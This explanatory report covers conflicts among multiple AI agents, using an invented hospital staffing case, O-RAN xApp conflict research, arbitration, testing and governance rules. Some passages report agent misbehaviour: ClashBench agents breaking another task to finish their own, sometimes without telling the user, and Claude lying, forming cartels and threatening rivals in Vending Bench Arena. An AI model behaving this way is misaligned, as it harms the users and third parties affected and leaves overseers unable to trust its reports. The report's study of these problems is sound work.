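A constraint solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions. An analyst can describe what each agent may do, then have the solver look for a permitted situation that breaks the joint constraint. For the hospital ward, the description might contain four rules:

- The theatre agent may add patients until all 24 beds are full.
- At five o'clock, the ward agent keeps one nurse for every four patients present and may lend out the rest.
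- The staffing agent may add a nurse for the evening only if at least four overtime hours remain.
- The ward must never have more than four patients per nurse.

The solver might return a situation with 20 patients, five nurses, two remaining overtime hours and one new operation. The operation breaks the rule because it leaves five nurses with 21 patients.

Suppose the hospital responds by letting the theatre agent book an operation only if enough nurses are on duty. If the description includes the order of events, the solver finds another failure. At ten to five, while six nurses are on duty, the theatre agent books four operations. At five, the ward agent counts the 20 patients present and lends out a nurse. The ward agent must therefore count patients who are due as well as those who have arrived.

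The solver finds no failure when both changes are made and the agents act one at a time, which a database transaction can ensure. If it has searched every case, this proves that the rules as written cannot break the limit. The proof does not cover events outside the description, such as a nurse going home sick, which can still leave the ward short.

A solver can also rule out false alarms. Given the times of the lending and the handover, it would find no situation that triggers both rules.

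### Conflicts in a shared mobile network

Mobile phone operators face a similar problem with software from different suppliers. In an open radio access network (O-RAN), a controller runs small programs called xApps, which adjust the network at intervals of ten milliseconds to one second. One xApp might save energy while another raises download speeds. Many use machine learning, but they can take far fewer kinds of action than agents built on language models.

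The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the standards, recognises three kinds of conflict. The network examples in the table come from *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025), and the hospital examples are invented.

| Kind | What happens | In a mobile network | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two programs control the same setting | Two xApps both set how much radio capacity each service receives | Two agents change the same nurse's shift |
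| Indirect | Two programs control different settings with a known effect on the same result | One xApp assigns capacity and another sets transmit power, and both affect download speed | One agent books patients and another lends nurses, and both affect the number of patients per nurse |
| Implicit | Two programs control different settings that interact in a way that is not apparent | One xApp changes the bandwidth and disturbs another's division of capacity | Earlier discharges fill the clinics, which nobody expected |

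*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) criticises the Alliance's definitions as unclear, especially the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts. Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, distinguish the two by whether anyone can observe the dependency. By this definition, an implicit conflict becomes indirect once engineers discover the dependency.

### How PACIFISTA predicts conflicts

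PACIFISTA is a method for deciding which xApps an operator can run together. It has five steps:

1. **Manifest:** the developer lists the settings that the xApp controls. This is part of a declared footprint.
2. **Profile:** testers run the xApp in a simulated or emulated network. They record how often it chooses each setting and how the network performs, with a separate profile for each set of conditions, such as the number of phones and the amount of traffic.
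3. **Detection:** the program draws arrows from xApps to the settings they control, and from settings to the other settings and performance measures they affect. Two xApps with arrows to one setting are in direct conflict. If their arrows lead through different settings to one measure, they may be in indirect conflict.
4. **Severity:** the program compares the profiles of each pair of xApps and calculates a score between 0 and 1.
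5. **Selection:** the operator ranks the xApps and sets a maximum score. The program goes down the ranking and leaves out any xApp whose score with one already selected is too high.

The score measures how differently two xApps make the network perform. For each performance measure, let F₁(x) be the share of observations at or below x in one profile, and F₂(x) the share in the other. The distance between the profiles is

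d = √( (1/L) ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx )

where L is the range of observed values. Suppose one xApp always delivers a speed of 4, while another delivers 2 half the time and 4 the rest. The curves differ by 0.5 everywhere between 2 and 4, so the distance is √0.5, or about 0.71. The program combines the distances for the measures that the operator cares about, for example by averaging them.

Brach del Prever and colleagues tested five simple xApps in an emulated network with one base station and six users. Each xApp gave a different average share of capacity to a service for heavy data use. The table shows the severity scores for that service.

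| | xApp 2 | xApp 3 | xApp 4 | xApp 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xApp 1 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| xApp 2 | | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| xApp 3 | | | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| xApp 4 | | | | 0.00 |

If the operator ranks the xApps from 1 to 5 and sets a maximum of 0.25, the program selects only xApps 1 and 2. With a maximum of 0.5, it also selects 3 and 4. Higher scores went with greater losses. Compared with xApp 1 alone, data speeds were about 16 per cent lower with xApp 2 and 32 per cent lower with xApp 5. When xApp 1 shared the network with one other xApp at a time, the assigned capacity fluctuated more when their preferred settings were further apart.

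The score of 0.00 between xApps 4 and 5 is probably a mistake. It would mean the two have identical effects, but then their scores with xApp 1 should be the same, and they are 0.33 and 0.59.

Compatibility also depends on conditions. For a service that needs fast responses but little capacity, no score exceeded 0.02, because a small share of capacity was enough. An operator that banned xApp 5 everywhere would lose it in places where it did no harm.

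PACIFISTA's score can miss shortages when agents share a supply, because it compares how programs behave separately. Identical programs score zero, so two identical agents that each take eight nurses from a pool of ten would score zero, although together they need 16. The score detects programs that push the same setting in different directions, but not programs whose combined demand exceeds the supply. Profiling several xApps together as a single program would reveal the shortage, but testers would have to choose which groups to run.

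Operators also cannot yet use the score to predict how much performance they will lose. Brach del Prever and colleagues leave modeling the relationship between the two to future work.

Finally, the arrows can show only links that engineers know or can infer from data. According to *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), a method called GRAPHICA uses machine learning to predict all three kinds of conflict and identify the xApps that cause them. It learns from data on conflicts, which an organisation installing its first agents would not have.

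### A million groups of 20 agents

Twenty agents can form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and 1,048,555 groups of two or more. If each test took a minute, testing the pairs would take just over three hours, and testing every group would take about two years.

Footprints can sharply reduce the number of groups to test. If the 20 agents fall into four sets of five, and the sets share nothing with each other, only 104 groups need testing. When one agent changes, testers need to repeat only the tests that include it, so they retest 19 pairs instead of 190. Both shortcuts can miss a conflict if a footprint is incomplete.

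An organisation that always runs all 20 agents together could start by testing that one group. Smaller groups still matter, because one agent may crash while the others keep running. But the number of situations to test is a bigger problem than the number of groups. If each agent can be in one of five states, such as idle, busy or waiting for a reply, 20 agents have about 95 trillion combinations of states.

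### Combinatorial testing

Combinatorial testing reduces the work by including every small combination of agents in at least one test. For example, eight test runs are enough to cover every pair of the 20 agents in all four arrangements: both on, both off, and each on without the other. Testers switch each agent on in four of the eight runs, always including the first, and give every agent a different set of four.

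There are 35 such sets, enough to give each of the 20 agents a different one. Any two agents are both on in the first run. Their sets are different but the same size, so each agent is on in some run where the other is off. Because the two sets share at least the first run, they cover at most seven runs together, which leaves a run with both agents off.

The case for testing small combinations comes from studies of conventional software. In the early 2000s, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and other software. One or two factors were enough to trigger most failures, and no failure required more than six.

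This evidence may not carry over to agents, because a conflict over a shared supply can involve any number of them. If there are ten nurses and each agent takes one, testing every group of six agents would miss the shortage that appears only when an eleventh agent needs a nurse.

Because agents built on language models can behave differently from run to run, testers also have to repeat each test. If two agents conflict in 10 per cent of runs, testers need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the conflict at least once.

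Agents that adapt have no fixed list of states. For example, the theatre agent's actions on Thursday may depend on notes that other agents wrote on Monday. Combinatorial testing is still useful for factors that the organisation can set, such as which agents are running, how many patients arrive and how much overtime remains.

### Running the agents together

Simulating the agents together can reveal conflicts that nobody predicted from their footprints. The hospital could copy its booking, bed and staffing systems, replay a busy week from the past year, and let all three agents act on the copies. It should also run each agent alone on the same week, to distinguish conflicts between agents from faults in a single agent.

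Whether a test finds a conflict depends heavily on which situations it includes. In *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) ran two xApps on a real radio network with two services, A and B. One xApp favoured service A, and the other always split capacity equally. A test with one phone on each service would have found no conflict, because both xApps calculated a 50–50 split. When a third phone joined service A, the first xApp's formula gave A about 58 per cent, while the second still gave it 50, and the xApps overrode each other every few seconds.

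Simulations also tend to leave out real workloads. A simulated nurse may answer every message immediately, but a real nurse may be busy helping a patient, and the delay may lead an agent to ask again or make other arrangements.

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing, in which the potential harm from a failure increases gradually. After a simulation, the hospital could let its agents read live data and propose actions without carrying them out. The agents would then work with realistic data but would not fully interact, because the theatre agent's proposed operations would not fill any beds for the ward agent to react to. The hospital would therefore also need a trial on one ward, with staff ready to step in.

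### Arbitration while the agents run

An arbiter is a person, rule or program with authority to decide between conflicting agents. Sultana and colleagues used the simplest kind of automatic arbiter, a fixed priority. Every command passed through a central program. If both xApps sent commands to set the capacity of the same service, the program rejected the one from the xApp designed to split capacity equally.

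The researchers ran the network ten times with the arbiter and ten times without. The arbiter reduced the variation in each phone's download speed, measured by the standard deviation, by 78 per cent, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second. Average speed was slightly higher with the arbiter, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The network became stable because the arbiter overrode the second xApp in every conflict, so switching that xApp off would have worked just as well in this experiment.

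Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, tested an arbiter that does not intervene in every conflict. In their simulation, one xApp asks for more transmit power to reach phones with weak signals, while another asks for less to save energy. The arbiter predicts the weakest signal half a second ahead and compares it with the operator's minimum of −95 dBm, on a scale where numbers closer to zero mean a stronger signal. Tests had shown that about 95 per cent of such predictions were within 3.36 decibels of the true value. When the two requests are equal and opposite, the arbiter has three options:

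- **Tolerate:** if the signal is −91.64 dBm or stronger, it would stay above the minimum even with an error of 3.36 decibels, so the arbiter lets both requests through.
- **Mitigate:** if the signal is weaker than −98.36 dBm, it would miss the minimum even with an error that large in its favour, so the arbiter reduces or blocks the power cut.
- **Defer:** in between, the arbiter holds back the power cut and waits for the next measurement. After two such delays it has to mitigate.

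The simulated network had 13 base stations and 117 devices. The table shows the averages over 20 runs.

| Arbiter | Data speed (Mbit/s) | Energy (joules) | Signal below minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Fixed priority for coverage | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Tolerate, defer or mitigate | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

Both arbiters were better than none, but it is hard to explain why the other arbiter outperformed fixed priority. Fixed priority already rejected every conflicting power cut, and letting some cuts through should not strengthen the signal. Wadud and colleagues attribute the gain to how their method manages each intervention, but don't explain further.

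The reported 30 per cent reduction in interventions also depends on not counting deferrals as interventions. In a run with 400 conflicts, the new arbiter mitigated 280, deferred 101 and tolerated 19. If deferrals are counted, the reduction is only 4.75 per cent. The experiment covered a single direct conflict between two xApps whose effects are unusually easy to predict.

Agents with broader powers may do damage before an arbiter can act. *ClashBench* (2026) tests agents that need a resource, such as memory or disk space, that another task is already using. In 44.5 per cent of runs, the new agent finished its own task by making the existing task fail. Sometimes it recognised the conflict and went ahead without telling the user. The benchmark creates conflicts on purpose, so the figure does not measure how often this happens in ordinary work. The results suggest that an arbiter should control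 access to the resource itself, because an agent may not report the conflict.

Run-time monitors are also limited, because their guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. Dantas and colleagues found them to be the most mature way of enforcing safety rules on language-model agents, and in one study of household agents, a monitor reduced unsafe actions by about 65 per cent. But a monitor that approves each booking separately could still let the ward fill up, unless it also keeps a running total for the whole ward.

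### Choosing between advance checks and arbitration

Checking agents in advance can prevent conflicts, but it may exclude agents that would rarely conflict. Suppose two hospital agents would conflict in 2 per cent of hours. If the hospital refuses to run them together, it loses their combined benefit in the other 98 per cent. An arbiter could let both run and overrule one when they conflict.

Arbitration suits decisions that are easy to reverse. If an xApp lowers the transmit power too far, another command can raise it half a second later. The hospital cannot reverse an operation, so it should check that a nurse is available before the operation starts. It could still leave minor conflicts, such as two requests for the same porter, to an arbiter.

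An arbiter also depends on work done beforehand. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* points out that systems that watch for performance drops detect a conflict only after it has done some harm. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) describes a controller that can warn earlier by comparing each new command with those it has already allowed for related settings, but engineers must first work out which settings are related. In the hospital, a monitor can warn about operations and nurses only if somebody has already linked the two.

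Someone also has to decide in advance which agent's request takes priority. In Sultana and colleagues' experiment, the choice was easy because service A was for priority customers. A hospital arbiter would have to choose between a patient waiting for surgery and a neighbouring ward that needs a nurse, and neither the surgical nor the nursing department could set that priority alone.

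## Who approves the combination and who settles conflicts

In the invented hospital, three departments each approved one agent, but nobody approved the three together. No department could have done so, because the surgical department has no say over overtime and the finance department cannot postpone an operation. Even if a compatibility check had predicted the nurse shortage, nobody who received the result would have had the authority to act on all of it.

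Outside suppliers widen the gap, because a supplier can test its own agent but does not know what else the hospital runs. Reid and colleagues recommend that someone identifiable be answerable for each agent's actions. A hospital could do this for every agent and still have nobody answerable for keeping to the limit of four patients per nurse.

### Three tiers of governance

In a 2026 report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. The table applies the tiers to four powers needed to prevent or settle conflicts.

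| Power | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations follow agreed rules | Open environment with no common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the agents | The organisation | The members, through a shared identity system | Nobody, because agents identify themselves only if their owners choose to |
| Test them together | The organisation | The members jointly, if their agreement requires it | Nobody, although an organisation can test its own agent against simulated strangers |
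| Stop them | The organisation | Each member for its own agents, and the shared platform for any agent on it | Each organisation for its own agents only |
| Set priorities | The organisation | The agreement, or an arbitrator it names | Nobody, so an agent can only refuse to deal with another |

Reid and colleagues count a division or even a team as an organisation if it has its own governing authority, so the hospital may not belong in the first column as a single organisation. If the chief executive has never given anyone power over all three agents, the hospital's departments resemble three separate companies without even a contract between them. The hospital can fix this more easily than three companies could, because the chief executive can appoint someone with that power.

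An agent bought from a supplier can still belong in the first column. When the supplier runs the agent or its language model, Reid and colleagues treat the supplier and the customer as jointly deploying one agent. The hospital then has authority over the agent but may need the supplier to carry out the hospital's decisions. The hospital's contract should therefore require the supplier to stop the agent on request and to announce changes to the model.

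An agent can also move to another tier without any change to its own software. Suppose the hospital's agent orders dressings by emailing a sales clerk at the supplier. If the supplier replaces the clerk with an agent, the hospital's agent is now dealing with one that the hospital does not govern and has never tested.

In open environments, even an emergency stop is hard to arrange. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across many platforms. Reid and colleagues add that an operator who stopped other people's agents might not have legal protection for doing so.

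### Keeping a register of agents

Whoever approves the combination needs to know which agents exist. A register built from purchase orders would miss some, because suppliers now add agents to office software that organisations already have. It could also miss the temporary agents that other agents start. These may keep running after the agent that started them shuts down, unless someone has arranged for them to stop too.

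Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identity and linking it to a named owner. They describe three ways in which an organisation can lose that link:

- Several people's agents use the same account.
- One agent works for many people, and the log does not record whose request it was following.
- The identity system has no field for the person responsible.

An organisation can fix all three with existing technology. It can also give temporary agents an expiry time, so that forgotten ones stop automatically.

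A register of the agents in an open environment would be far less complete. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. A company whose agent meets two others there may be unable to tell whether the same person owns both.

### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems, but neither the Act nor its supporting draft standards have a separate category for agents, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use, such as employment decisions or credit scoring, according to the law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026).

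Whether agents conflict depends on what they share, so their intended use is a poor guide. An agent with a harmless purpose, such as ordering bed linen, can still use up a budget that a high-risk agent relies on.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) partly cover groups of agents. According to another law firm, Arthur Cox, they extend the high-risk category to connected agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. An employer probably could not avoid the category by dividing a hiring decision among five agents. But agents that conflict by accident may not be coordinating, and the guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk, not how to test it. They are not binding, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission consulted on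 the draft until 23 July 2026.

Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. Annex IV requires their technical documentation to describe how they interact with other AI systems, where applicable. These duties fall on the provider of each system. A provider could meet them by testing how its agent copes with a refused request or a changed record. Neither provision requires anyone to test the particular set of agents that a hospital has bought from different suppliers.

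The high-risk rules also do not apply yet. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives the proposed start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The change to those dates took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

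Singapore's framework deals with groups of agents more directly, but it only recommends measures to organisations (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA warns that responsibility can become diffuse when many people and companies contribute to an agent, and recommends defining everyone's duties in advance, including those of outside suppliers. The May 2026 version added the whole system's complexity to the factors organisations should assess. It also added advice on managing changes, because a small change can have a disproportionate effect in a complex system. A hospital that followed this advice would have good reason to review the theatre agent when another department changed the ward agent.

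In the United States, the standards institute NIST runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which produces voluntary guidelines, supports common protocols, and funds research on identity for agents that deal with people and with one another. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the initiative covers reliable interaction among agents from different vendors, and its results may influence what buyers and regulators demand. This work would help a hospital identify an agent and send it a message in a format it can read, but the hospital would still need a way to decide which of two legitimate agents gets the last available nurse.

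### What developers test

Developers report how they tested a model in its system card, which they publish when they release it. A buyer may look there for tests of how the model's agents behave in groups, but in August 2026 Anderson observed that these cards contained almost no multi-agent evaluations. The only exceptions he found were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses, and some basic tests of multi-agent capability in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. His observation does not cover models released since then.

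Vending Bench Arena, the one recurring test, shows why buyers would want more such tests. In it, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to withstand hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. A developer's training decisions can therefore change how agents treat one another, and tests of a single agent may not reveal the change.

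Even with better system cards, the hospital would need its own checks, because the developer cannot know which agents the hospital will combine. But a card could report how often copies of a model take more than their share of a limited resource, and whether they stop when an arbiter overrules them. Both would help the hospital choose a supplier.

### What an arbiter needs

Suppose the hospital has its evening duty manager settle conflicts between the theatre, ward and staffing agents. The manager needs precedence rules, someone to refer hard cases to, and a safe default to use until a decision is made.

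Only someone with authority over all three departments can set the precedence rules. For example, the staffing limit might outrank a routine operation, and an emergency operation might outrank the staffing limit. A doctor should decide which operations are emergencies, rather than the theatre agent, because an agent whose objective is to shorten the waiting list would have a reason to apply that label too often.

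When no rule fits, the decision goes to the lowest-ranking person with authority over every agent involved. For surgery, nursing and finance, that may be the chief operating officer, who is unlikely to be available at half past five to settle a question about one nurse. The officer can delegate the decision to a duty manager, but the manager needs enough authority for that to help. On the evening described earlier, the ward needed four hours of overtime and had two left. A duty manager who could not exceed the weekly limit by two hours would have to postpone the operations or get the sixth nurse back.

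Reid and colleagues recommend that human reviewers have the power to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools, undo actions that have not yet taken effect, and switch to manual working. Without these powers, the duty manager could refuse the next request but do nothing about a plan already in progress. Stopping an agent also has to stop any helpers it has started, and agents should recheck their authority before each important action.

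While the manager is deciding, the theatre agent could reserve the operating slots without sending for the patients, which keeps both options open for a while. A doctor must be able to override this default, because a patient with a ruptured appendix may be in more danger from waiting than from a crowded ward. A default can also favour one side. If no operation takes place until the nursing department answers, the department has little reason to answer quickly. The hospital could set a deadline, after which the question goes to a more senior manager.

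The booking system should enforce the arbiter's decision, because agents may not respond reliably to messages about priority. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more willing to defer to other agents. An agent trained this way might give way to any agent that claims priority. Anderson also worries that training agents to resist exploitation could tie them more closely to their current goals, so they might not give way even to a real arbiter.

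The duty manager should not also be responsible for one of the agents, just as an accountant should not both approve payments and sign the cheques.

Separate companies have no shared manager, so their agreement has to name an arbitrator, define what counts as evidence, and allow a period for cancelling important deals. Reid and colleagues illustrate the need with a hypothetical purchase of server hardware. The buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during negotiations that last several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If both agents had belonged to one company, a manager could have cancelled the deal. Instead, the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process, and by then the seller may have shipped the goods.

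### Responsibility when every agent complied

After a failure, investigators usually look for the agent or person that caused it. As Reid and colleagues point out, better logs help when the records are incomplete or the decisive step is hard to find. But investigators cannot use them to find a single culprit when causation is diffuse, as in the breach on the hospital ward.

By a common test, a party is responsible for a harm if the harm would not have happened without its action. This test gives odd results for groups of agents. When the three scheduling agents each claim four relief nurses from the pool of ten, removing any one agent would end the shortage, so all three are responsible by this test. If a fourth agent also claims four nurses, the shortage grows from two nurses to six, yet by the same test none of the agents is responsible, because any three of them would still need twelve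 nurses.

Blaming the last agent to act is no better. On the hospital's difficult evening, the staffing agent acted last, refusing the overtime. But its mandate required it to refuse, and by then the sixth nurse had left and the patients had arrived.

Reid and colleagues recommend attaching accountability to roles the organisation has assigned in advance, such as the owner of a system or the person who approves it. The hospital could make its chief nurse responsible for the limit of four patients per nurse. After a breach, it would ask whether the chief nurse had arranged for someone to monitor the total and act on a warning, rather than which agent was to blame. This is fair only if the chief nurse also has the power to halt theatre bookings. Otherwise, the hospital would have chosen someone to blame but done nothing to make another breach less likely.

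Naming a responsible person inside the hospital does not settle who would owe an injured patient compensation, particularly if three suppliers built the agents. Reid and colleagues note that there may be no decisive contributor to sue, and leave to lawyers the question of whether existing legal doctrines can handle such cases.

### The case against central approval

The main objection to central approval is that it would be slow. Suppose a hospital has 60 agents, its departments change each one about once a month, and a central office takes a day to review each change. That would occupy three people full time. Departments might avoid useful updates or make them without reporting them. The reviewers could also become overloaded and approve changes without reading them properly.

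Central reviewers also cannot foresee everything that agents with broad tasks will do. According to Reid and colleagues, many such systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour that they cannot describe in advance. Organisations usually respond by restricting an agent until they can list its possible actions, which also makes it less useful. As alternatives, Reid and colleagues suggest approving an agent's plans rather than the agent itself, or gradually giving it more freedom as evidence of good work builds up, as an organisation would with an apprentice. They caution that an apprentice can be answerable for mistakes in a way that software cannot.

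One reply to the objection is that most changes don't need central review, so an organisation can limit it to agents whose declared footprints overlap. If only a quarter of the hospital's monthly changes affect something that another agent also uses, the office has 15 to review instead of 60, which is less than one person's work.

This saves little when nearly every agent draws on the same resource, such as the nurses' time. In that case, the hospital can put one person in charge of dividing the resource among the agents. A department with a new agent then needs one approval from the manager of the nurse pool instead of agreement from every other agent's owner, and the manager only has to check the total.

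If the hospital reviews only overlapping footprints, the quality of those footprints matters more. The theatre agent's footprint did not mention nurses, so the hospital might have approved it without involving the nursing department. A better form would ask what other people have to do after the agent acts, which would have led the surgical department from operations to beds and from beds to nurses. Some effects will still be missing from the form, but the duty manager's power to halt bookings covers part of that gap. A manager who learns that 24 patients are due on a ward with five nurses can act without having predicted which agents would cause the problem.
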